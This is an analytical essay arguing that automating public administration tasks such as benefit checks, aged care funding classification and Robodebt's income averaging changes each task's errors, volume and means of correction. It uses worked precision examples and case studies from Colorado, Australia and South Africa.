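# When replacing people with an AI system changes the task itself

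## The assumption that a machine can take over a task unchanged

Suppose a benefits office pays several thousand households but can investigate only a few hundred of them closely each year. Its staff have long chosen which ones by reading through the files and picking those that looked odd. The office then buys software that scores every file overnight and gives the investigators a list each morning. The law on eligibility hasn't changed, staff still carry out the investigations, and the managers describe the software as a new tool for the same job.

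That description rests on the like-for-like assumption, the belief that automating an existing task leaves its purpose and risks unchanged. If the assumption is true, whatever justified the old way of working (legal advice, a public consultation, years of experience) also justifies the new one. Otherwise, the office needs a fresh review, meaning a new assessment of whether and how to do the task.

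The assumption is that both the task's purpose and its risk profile stay the same. A task's purpose is what the organisation wants from it, which here is to stop wrong payments. Its risk profile is who the task can harm, how, how often, how badly, and how likely the harm is to be corrected. The managers may be right that the purpose is the same and still be wrong about the risk profile, because the software may send investigators to different families, or to the same families again and again.

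For the assumption to hold, six properties of the task have to stay the same:

- Cases handled: the same kinds of people and files come up for a decision.
- Information used: the decision rests on the same facts about them.
- Rule or target: the same rule settles the outcome, or the outcome that a model predicts stands for the same goal that staff pursued.
- Errors: mistakes are as frequent as before, of the same kind, and fall on the same people.
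- Volume: the office makes about as many decisions as it used to.
- Means of correction: someone who receives a wrong decision has the same chance of getting it put right.

A change in one of these can be for the better. If software halves the number of wrongly opened investigations, for example, it has changed the errors in a way few claimants would object to. But the office has to check whether a change is an improvement, and managers who believe the task is the same have little reason to do so.

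Errors need the most careful tracking of the six, because a single accuracy figure leaves out most of what matters. Suppose the software reviews 100 files, and a full investigation of each would find a problem in 10 of them.

| | Software flags the file | Software passes the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Nothing is wrong | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

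The base rate is the share of all checked files that have the problem, 10 of 100, or 10%. A false positive is a file that the software flags although it has no problem, and there are 12. The false positive rate is the share of problem-free files that the software flags, 12 of 90, or about 13%. Precision is the share of flagged files that have the problem, 8 of 20, or 40%. So a vendor can truthfully report that the software leaves about 87% of blameless claimants alone, even though most of the investigations it triggers concern people whose files have no problem.

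Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the software. Suppose the same program, with the same rates of success and error, checks 1,000 files of which only 20 have a problem. It finds 16 of them but also flags about 131 files without one, so its precision drops to 11%.

Software and staff can also make the same number of errors on different files. The software in the table gets 14 files wrong, counting the two it misses. Staff who also got 14 wrong could easily have got a different 14 wrong. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recalls a dispute about who bears such errors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, had a false positive rate nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones.

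### Three forms of automation

How much the task changes depends on what the software takes over. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish three forms of automation. The benefits office could buy any of them.

The office may already have a handbook that tells staff which files to investigate. Programmers can code those rules into software, without machine learning, and apply them to every file. The new task keeps the old policy and becomes more consistent, since identical files get the same treatment whoever is on duty. But programmers make mistakes in translating the rules, and where the handbook is vague they decide what it means, though nobody gave them authority over policy. The software also takes in only the facts that somebody thought of beforehand. Barocas, Hardt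 and Narayanan cite a system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that a certain person had none because the person was an amputee. A caseworker with discretion, meaning room to depart from a rule or weigh facts it does not mention, could easily have taken the amputation into account.

If there is no handbook and staff go by experience, the office can train a model to imitate their judgements, using the files they picked and passed over in earlier years. The chapter's example is essay grading. A model that learns from teachers' marks reproduces the teachers' prejudices, though it may reduce inconsistency between teachers. It can also introduce new errors that are harder to see. Good essays tend to contain sophisticated vocabulary, so a model can match the teachers' marks fairly well by rewarding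 long words, without checking whether an essay is coherent or true. It can therefore agree closely with human graders overall and still make very different errors. People who think of the model as a copy of the old graders are unlikely to look for those errors, and its marks may seem more objective than the judgements behind them.

The office can also disregard what staff did and train a model on outcomes, in this case which past files turned out to contain a wrong payment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this predictive optimization and regard it, unlike the other two forms, as a radical departure from traditional decision-making. In traditional university admissions, people argue over how much achievement, character and special circumstances should count. With predictive optimization, they choose a target, such as college grades, which is the measurable outcome that the model predicts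 in place of the real goal. The data then largely determine how much everything else counts. At best, the new task keeps the old goal, but it adds a rule that nobody wrote or debated. Anyone with the data can also measure how accurate the new process is, which wasn't possible with the old one.

The chapter also points out that people can apply a learned rule by hand, as police officers do when they patrol the areas a model has picked out. No machine has replaced the officers, but the task has changed more than it would have if software had simply executed the old handbook. We can therefore learn little about how much a task has changed from whether a person is still present when the decision is made.

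### The substitution myth

Doubts about like-for-like replacement predate these AI systems and come from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained 11 statements about what humans and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them. In the list, humans are better at judgement, improvisation and inductive reasoning, and machines are better at routine repetition, quick responses and computation. Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever performs it better. Researchers later nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

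A designer can give one function of a job to a machine and leave the others unchanged only if the functions are separate. In 1997, Sarter and colleagues called the assumption that this is possible the "substitution myth". Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, describe it as the notion that new technology can seamlessly replace human functions and improve a system's output without fundamentally altering the system's structure.

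Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They criticized the practice of deciding "who does what" for treating automation as a transfer of some quantity of work from people to machines. They also rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that designers can use to divide tasks. They advised designers to ask how people and automation can get along together instead of who does what.

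*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives an example from a 1996 study of operating theatres. Anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass, but they had to work around its design before every procedure to be able to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and called that window up. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. The equipment had taken over part of the monitoring, but it had also created an elaborate chore that no designer had planned.

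Hollnagel and Dekker attribute such surprises to the gap between work as imagined and work as done. The benefits office has that gap too. Its managers can describe how staff are supposed to pick files, but if one experienced caseworker always rings the family before opening an investigation and nobody has written that down, the software specification will leave out the call.

It is unclear how far this applies to decisions about claimants. Dekker and Woods made an argument but did not measure the effect, and the research tradition behind it developed around aviation and industrial plants. That research is mainly concerned with the person who works alongside the machine. Newer evidence on office work is thin. Shukla and colleagues read more than 120 articles by user-experience designers, plus 62 Reddit posts with their comments. Most of the designers were enthusiastic about generative AI,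 though one complained that having to verify its output cancelled out the time saved. Such remarks show what some practitioners notice, but not how common the problem is. Claimants do not operate the system, so its effects on them need separate evidence.

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list, arguing that it captures the most important regularity of automation, that people automate a function when a machine does it better. But they treat the list as a theory of which functions get automated, and say that it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. Even if the list is right about what organisations hand over to machines, it does not explain what happens to the task afterwards.

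### The human standard of comparison

None of this shows that the old way worked well. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out that human decision-makers are opaque and biased, as critics say machine learning is, and that they also get tired and forget. They argue that government already runs on algorithms, if the word covers the workings of the human brain and the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. A public official therefore has to judge whether the human or the machine kind will work better.

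A companion paper, *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), reports that decisions on social security disability benefits in the United States differ markedly from one official to another, and that criminal sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race. It also cites studies suggesting that machine learning could cut jailing by up to 42% with no change in crime if applied to bail decisions. Environmental regulators could identify as many as 600% more violators by using it to choose which industrial plants to inspect for water pollution, a task very like the benefits office's own. One shared system may also be easier to repair than a large workforce is to retrain. Delays do harm too. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), by the same authors in The Regulatory Review, points to a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns at the US tax agency, which planned to hire up to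 10,000 people to work through it.

If the caseworkers picked files partly by surname, and the software finds more wrong payments while troubling fewer innocent families, keeping the caseworkers also harms people. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, Coglianese says that the alternative to a digital algorithm is a human one, never a "Platonic ideal".

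This is a strong argument that automation changes tasks for the better, but it doesn't support the belief that automation leaves them as they were. A more accurate system has, by definition, changed the errors. Coglianese and Lai want officials to establish the gain case by case, with goals they can state precisely, relevant and current data, and a check that the system improves on the status quo. Coglianese writes that proposals to automate major parts of administration need suitable analysis, "as with any change". A manager who skips the comparison on the ground that nothing has changed cannot rely on their conclusion.

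The bail and pollution figures are projections of what a model would achieve, not results that an agency recorded. As Narayanan points out, the bail study also does not settle how much risk justifies locking somebody up. To study that question, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to warrant detention. A more accurate system that serves the same goal is an improvement only if the goal was sound and somebody has decided how much risk justifies acting.

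Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object to comparing software with a single person's judgement. Organisations rarely leave hiring, credit or university admissions to one person. They use formal rules, several people with set roles, and procedures that let those affected see the grounds of a decision and challenge it. Software usually replaces some part of that arrangement rather than a mind. These safeguards exist because human judgement is flawed, so its flaws are a reason against replacing them with software. They quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who writes that conventional systems require decision-makers to give reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error".

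Coglianese and Lai partly anticipate the objection. They count administrative procedures among their human algorithms, and they tell officials to plan for accountability. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan concede that bureaucracies can be capricious and dehumanising. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to include on the human side of the comparison. Coglianese and Lai focus on how groups make individual errors worse, such as through groupthink and free riding, and say much less about the second reader or the appeal that catches an error. Those protections are also the part most likely to disappear with automation. They need people, as Narayanan observes, and organisations automate largely to pay fewer people. He finds the protections missing especially often where automated systems accuse people of welfare fraud.

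Suppose the staff at the benefits office wrongly opened 12 investigations a month, and a phone call from the family cleared up 10 of them within days. That left two families a month in lasting trouble. If software wrongly opens only six a month but the office has closed its phone line, all six families are left in lasting trouble.

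## Turning rules and judgement into software

Even coding the existing handbook can change the benefits office's task, although the office has already settled its policy. A handbook written for caseworkers leaves them a good deal to work out as they go, and a program can't run until somebody has worked it out for every file.

Suppose the handbook requires staff to investigate any household whose income has "risen significantly without explanation". The programmer needs a number for "significantly" and picks 20%. The programmer must also choose which months to compare, and the handbook allows more than one choice. If a family earned 1,000 in January, 1,150 in February and 1,330 in March, its income never rose by more than 16% in a month, so a program that compares each month with the one before passes the file. A program that compares March with January finds a rise of 33% and flags it.

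"Without explanation" is harder to program. A caseworker could read any letter the family had sent. The program needs a field with a list of reasons, and the programmer includes a new job, longer hours and an inheritance. The list omits a family whose adult son has moved back in and pays rent. The programmer also has to decide what an empty field means. If it counts as "no explanation", the office will investigate families whose letters nobody has typed in.

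The programmer may well make all of these choices without telling a manager, and none of them is a bug. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Citron (2008) argues that programmers routinely change the substance of rules in this way, and that the altered rules amount to new policy. American administrative law provides for public participation when agencies make general rules, and for notice and a hearing when they decide individual cases. Citron objects that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, without either set of safeguards.

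Code can also influence policy before the policy is written. Citron expects agencies to favour rules made of simple questions and answers because these are easy to program, even where there are strong reasons for a subtler rule. A legal services worker she cites said that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

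### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit contains none of the handbook's vague words. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether this meant programmers would agree on how to enforce one. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, 52 programmers each wrote a program on their own that counted violations during an hour-long commute and issued mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and the researchers supplied realistic speed limits for the route.

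The researchers asked one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent, which allows for minor infractions. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. At that rate, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour. The police stationed at most two cars on the route on any day.

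One source of the difference was how each programmer counted offences. Officers with speed guns rarely face this question, because they take a reading and stop the car. The Prius produced a continuous stream of readings, so each programmer had to decide whether ten minutes of steady speeding was one offence or hundreds. Hills also pushed the car over the limit while its cruise control was set exactly to it. Most officers would let that go, since they usually tolerate an excess of 5 to 10 miles per hour, but a program does so only if a programmer includes that tolerance.

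The researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and that the other would accept if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

These were students without legal training, and part of the spread arose because the study gave the groups different instructions. Still, an instruction to follow the letter of the law doesn't specify how many offences a continuous stretch of speeding contains. The researchers concluded that someone with rule-making authority needs to decide such details, and they warned against outsourcing those decisions.

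Adding a lawyer to a software team may not be enough to ensure that it encodes the law correctly. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had 15 teams turn the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells users how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice the errors. A study of 15 student teams can't establish how often professional teams fail. Escher and colleagues attribute the errors to a gap in training. The computer scientists treated the text as a closed set of rules, the law students brought in its context, and the pairs had no method for combining the two.

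Code can also differ from the written rule deliberately. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system for calling balls and strikes, describes how baseball has a clear rule but chose to have its technology enforce something different. An organisation can likewise decide how strict its software should be, but it is then deciding something the written rule did not settle.

### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

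A system in use can differ widely from the law it is meant to apply. Citron found that between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determines eligibility for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other aid. The system applied coded rules and did not use machine learning.

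One of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer using income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another turned down pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The system violated Colorado law by refusing food stamps to people with past drug problems, and federal law by giving them to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. Escher and colleagues mention a question asking applicants whether they were "beggars", a word found in no legal text on the programme.

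The legislature had not asked for these changes. The statute was the same as before, but the software applied a different rule to applicants. A caseworker who misreads the rule on pregnancy harms her own clients until a colleague corrects her, whereas the software turned away pregnant women wherever in the state the rule applied. Citron puts the total at hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and miscalculated benefits. In an audit sample, 72% of food stamp applications and 41% of Medicaid cases contained at least one error.

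A newspaper reported the problem with the cancer rule in May 2005, but the fix came only in March 2007. In the meantime, staff entered fictitious data to get the right answers out of the system, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Caseworkers now had to know where the software was wrong and how to get around its errors.

Citron calls Colorado a worst case, so its error rates are a poor guide to other systems. But she adds that smaller distortions may be more dangerous, because nobody would find them. A rule that wrongly cost one family in 500 a few dollars a month might stay in use for decades, whereas Colorado's failures were large enough to produce lawsuits.

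The system still had problems after those repairs. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), an advocacy paper, blames the system's programming for wrongful losses of Medicaid after the pandemic, when states resumed checks on who was still eligible. Many people lost coverage because the system failed to register documents they had submitted. The paper also cites a 2023 audit which found that more than 85% of people denied benefits for missing information had never been told what information the state needed. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly ordered the state to redesign how it delivers benefits and replace the existing technology by July 2028.

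### Australia's aged care tool

In Colorado, everyone could eventually agree that the code was wrong because it contradicted the law. The dispute over home care in Australia is harder to settle, because the government says that the software applies the law and that staff therefore may not override the software.

An older Australian who wants publicly funded help at home first speaks to a trained assessor, who records the person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a classification, which determines the level of funding. According to papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, the algorithm has three layers. It first identifies what the person can do, then how well their present support meets their needs, and finally any "compounding factors" that make their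 situation more complex than that of others with similar scores.

This is a rule-based system, though its third layer consists of regression equations, which are formulas that weight several factors statistically. The first two layers appear in the public Aged Care Rules 2025, but the equations do not. An official pointed this out in an internal email in October 2025 and added that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it is not a black box.

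The department built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It wrote that it was prudent to run such systems for a period without letting them affect funding. Its review excluded the question of whether this system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

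The department removed that decision-maker's discretion anyway. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that, under early guidance, assessors would be able to override the tool, but the department withdrew this option before the tool went live in November 2025. Under the new manual, assessors could still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move a person from one level of ongoing home support to another. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers.

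It gave two reasons. Its legal advice was that the Rules set the criteria for each level so exactly that nobody could approve a different level. It also wanted people with similar needs to receive the same funding wherever they lived and whoever assessed them. The second reason deserves weight because two assessors with discretion can treat people with the same needs differently, and those who lose out may never learn of it. But discretion also lets an assessor help a person whose case the designers did not foresee.

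Consistent decisions can still be arbitrary, however. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman between decisions that are arbitrary because they vary without reason and those that are arbitrary because their criterion has no good basis. A coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers is consistent but still arbitrary in the second sense. Software removes the first kind of arbitrariness, but it can apply a baseless criterion to everyone.

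Liao counts 989 review requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It had affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so it altered 59% of those 224 decisions. Another 215 applicants had withdrawn and 102 requests had no legal standing. The 59% is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision. The increase in requests could partly reflect the new aged care law that took effect in November 2025. But a high rate of changes is hard to reconcile with the claim that the classifications need no human check.

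Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for the return of human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared the tool to Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that used automated calculations to pursue welfare debts. A Senate hearing revealed that the government had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The 2023 exercise had collected the data for building the algorithm but had not checked its decisions.

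The government's main defence is that the tool depends on what assessors put into it. The department prepared answers for assessors who asked how the algorithm could be right without their clinical judgement. It said they exercise that judgement when they fill in the tool, with the help of up to 11 clinically validated tests. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, has maintained that the tool works as intended. He said "An algorithm is just a process" when asked on the radio whether a human could override it.

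The defence is right that human judgement still enters the process. An assessor who underestimates someone's difficulty in walking will get a poor result from any algorithm. But judging how well a person walks is a narrower task than judging how much help they need. An assessor can answer every question correctly and still see that the total is wrong, just as a caseworker can see that an amputee has a foot problem. The department's prepared answer on hardship and other extenuating circumstances listed the three layers without saying where hardship would fit.

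In the same way, the tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. On June 3, 2026 the government announced a priority route for people with the disease. It later added an escalation route for complex cases whose funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Assessors may change the information that goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding.

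That corrects a wrong entry. It does less for a person whose relevant circumstances no field covers, and it could tempt assessors to change true answers until the algorithm produces the right funding, as staff in Colorado did. If they do, the algorithm will appear to work well in the department's records even though some of the data are false.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and asked for clear legal authority and effective human oversight. The Ombudsman's report came out on October 26. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and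 raised concerns about results that assessors cannot change even when they judge them clinically inappropriate.

A Senate committee went further in late November. Its interim report blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026) in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had already introduced a bill that would allow this and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. At the start of December 2026, assessors still could not replace the algorithm's classification for ongoing home support. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

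Two of the six properties changed in November 2025, although the purpose of the assessment was still to match care to need. The rule became binding where assessors had expected to be able to depart from it. The assessor in the room could also no longer correct the result, so the older person now has to request a correction in writing within 28 days. This is hardest for people who are frail or confused, who are also the people most in need of the care.

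### When every deposit is income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant raises the same problem over the word "income". The government introduced this small monthly payment during the pandemic for working-age adults with almost no means, and set the income limit at 624 rand a month. The social security agency tests income automatically by checking applicants against government databases and looking at deposits into their bank accounts. This system also matches data against fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning.

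Deposits are easy to count, but they aren't always income. A woman may receive 700 rand from her sister to buy school shoes for the sister's child, or borrow it from a neighbour and pay it back the following week. An official who asked her about the deposit would learn this within a minute, but an automated check that counts all deposits as income puts her over the income limit.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. The court found the broad treatment of income unlawful because it excluded people the grant was meant to help. It also rejected the restriction to online applications. The government then moved to appeal. The regulations themselves defined income broadly, so the programmers were not mainly to blame. A definition that is easy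 for software to apply can therefore change who gets help even when the code follows the regulations exactly.

### Choosing a target can change the purpose

A coded rule at least starts from a sentence that somebody wrote. When a model learns from past outcomes, the organisation's main decision is which outcome it should predict. That choice can shift the task away from its purpose even if the model predicts the outcome very well.

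Arrests are the standard example of a proxy. A police force wants to know where crime will happen or who will commit it, but no database records every crime, so developers use arrests. Suppose 10% of adults in each of two neighbourhoods commit some minor offence each year. Police arrest 40% of these offenders in the first neighbourhood, which is heavily patrolled, and 20% in the second, so the arrest rates are 4% and 2% of adults. A model trained on arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and a test against next year's arrests will confirm the rating if patrols stay the same. The force will read the gap as a difference in crime, although it comes from a difference in policing.

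*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, lists this mismatch between the target and the real goal as one of seven recurring flaws in systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future. Another is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. For example, a judge who knows that a defendant is likely to miss a court date still has to work out whether jail or a text message reminder would be the better response. The paper argues that these flaws undermine the systems' legitimacy and are hard to fix with better engineering.

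The benefits office would face the same choice. Its purpose is to stop wrong payments, including payments that are too small. If the developers train the model on money recovered from past investigations, it will not learn to look for underpaid families, because an investigation that ends with the office paying more recovers nothing. It will also select for investigation families who repay without a fight over those who know how to contest a demand. The office would make both changes unintentionally, having chosen the recovery figures because they were complete.

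The old task also had a target, but nobody had to say what it was. Caseworkers who picked files that "looked odd" might have been looking for fraud, large sums or honest mistakes, and two of them in the same office might have disagreed for years without finding out. Choosing a target for the software means deciding explicitly which of these it should look for.

Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang make a version of this point in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), which examines how American agencies already decide whom to help first, using waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding. Officials mostly choose by hand which categories of people get priority, such as veterans or families below an income threshold, and how much each category counts, rather than judging each applicant freely. Those choices need not rest on any stated measure of need, and groups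 with political influence can get themselves prioritised. To build a predictive model, developers must specify what they are prioritising, such as the risk of homelessness or the benefit a person would get from a home. Anyone who knows the specification can then ask whether it is the right aim, and whether the old categories served it.

Having to specify a goal is an advantage over a vague human rule, and it weakens arguments that rest only on a preference for the old way. But the goal specified can still be a bad one. There is far more data on arrests than on undetected crime, so an organisation that has to name something measurable is under pressure to name the wrong thing. The benefit also depends on who sees the specification. If "money recovered" appears in a document that the managers, the claimants' advocates and the legal team read before programming starts, somebody will probably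 ask about the families who are paid too little. If it appears only in the developers' code, nobody else will have had the chance to object.

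## What happens when each check becomes cheap

Even with the right rule and a well-chosen target, the benefits office can change its task by doing it more often. Its staff used to investigate a few hundred households a year because they had no time for more. Nobody had decided that a few hundred was the right number. Each investigation took days, so staff also had a strong reason to choose carefully and leave alone families whose files looked sound.

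Software that checks a file for a fraction of a cent removes both effects. Checking every file costs less than working out which ones to check, so the office will probably check them all. The checked files then include the suspicious ones and far more that nobody had reason to suspect, so the base rate falls.

Suppose a national agency's staff check 20,000 files a year that look wrong, and 60% of those files contain an error. The agency then replaces the staff with software that checks all 1,000,000 files, 5% of which contain an error. Among the files they check, both the staff and the software catch 90% of those with an error and wrongly flag 10% of those without one.

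| | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Files checked | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Files with a real error | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| Real errors found | 10,800 | 45,000 |
| Sound files | 8,000 | 950,000 |
| False positives | 800 | 95,000 |
| Precision | 93% | 32% |

The software and the staff each get 90% of their files right, but with the software, false positives rise from 800 to 95,000. Precision, the share of people sent an error letter who had actually been paid the wrong amount, falls from 93% to 32%. About two in three people who get a letter now have nothing wrong with their payments.

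The agency also finds 34,200 more real errors, including some families it had underpaid. That might justify another 94,200 false positives if a flag leads to a two-minute phone call, but probably not if it leads to a suspended payment.

The extra flags also make mistakes harder to correct. If one caseworker can investigate 500 flags a year, investigating them all used to take 23 caseworkers and now takes 280. An agency that bought software to save on staff is unlikely to hire that many, so it will investigate each flag less thoroughly or act on flags without investigating them.

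Much better software could solve the problem. To get back to 93% precision while still finding 90% of the errors, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.35% of sound files, down from 10%. The agency could also score every file and investigate only the 20,000 with the highest scores. It would then be as selective as the staff were, and might choose better. An agency doesn't have to act on every score, but one that has promised its government large savings will be tempted to.

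### Robodebt: from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, aimed to act on every mismatch the government's computers had found. It compared data sets and applied fixed arithmetic, without machine learning. The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprints the report's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

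Long before the scheme began, the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. This produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a 2017 report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn. The department ranked them by risk and investigated only the top 20,000 or so, because it lacked the resources to investigate the rest by hand. For each case it investigated, a compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay information. The department might then raise a debt.

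The department had stored its mismatches since 2010–11, and in early 2015 it proposed to go through all of them. The first stage alone covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. In September 2016 the scheme expanded from a limited release of about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 notices a week, so the department contacted as many people in a week as it had once reviewed in a year. It planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number.

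The department could do this because its officers no longer asked employers for pay records, which had been the expensive part of the work. Instead, a letter told recipients to go online and explain the mismatch. If they didn't, the system calculated a debt from the tax office's figure and could add a 10% penalty. Much of the work of checking had moved to recipients, who now had to disprove a debt that an officer would previously have had to establish. The Commission found that staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to force people online. The department's website had told recipients that they needed to keep payslips for only six months, but the letters asked about wages from up to five years earlier, and some of the employers had since gone out of business.

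The tax office's figure also didn't show what a person earned in each fortnight. Australian law bases benefits on fortnightly income, so that help arrives when the person has little or none. Employers reported a total, often for the whole financial year, and the system divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing, reports this, and receives a benefit. The system spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of income in each one, including the 13 when she was on benefit. If A$1,000 is more than a recipient may earn before the payment falls, the system calculates that the department overpaid her 13 times, even though she and her employer reported everything correctly. If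 the website shows her the annual total, which is correct, and she confirms it, the system raises the debt based on her answer.

Averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year doesn't coincide with the academic year. Officers had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed that the figure was right.

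One complaint Glenn investigated came from a woman he calls Ms H. She had stopped working for a business in November 2010 and told the department so when she claimed a benefit. The tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. The system averaged her pay across that year and calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and her employment contract, but the department wanted payslips, which she couldn't get because the business had changed hands several times. Staff told her that contacting the employer was her responsibility. A debt collection agency demanded immediate payment. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

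In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. According to the Commission's report, if that continued, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Averaging made some of these debts too low. The department had never modelled how many were too high or by how much.

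The base rate probably fell as well, though nobody measured it. The old reviews had selected the mismatches most likely to be overpayments, and the Commission thought those reviews had probably already uncovered most of the money. Glenn noted that staff had handled 100,000 generally higher-risk cases in an interim stage, so a larger share of the cases left for the automated system may not have been debts. Robodebt was therefore worse than the invented agency, whose software at least matched its staff in accuracy.

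In 2017, Glenn was nevertheless satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. He found that about 20% of cases ended without a debt after the recipient explained the mismatch, much as under the manual process, and he objected to calling this an error rate. But the 20% leaves out everyone who never saw the letter or didn't understand it. Those people received a debt calculated from averaged income, and the department counted it like any other. The Commission later found that officials had concealed critical information from the Ombudsman's office and presented the scheme as lawful.

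The like-for-like assumption appeared in the 2015 proposal to Cabinet, which promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal didn't mention averaging. When criticism grew in early 2017, ministers maintained that the system had not changed. That was true of the data matching, but a mismatch that had once been a reason to ask questions was now enough to create a debt, and all six properties of the task had changed.

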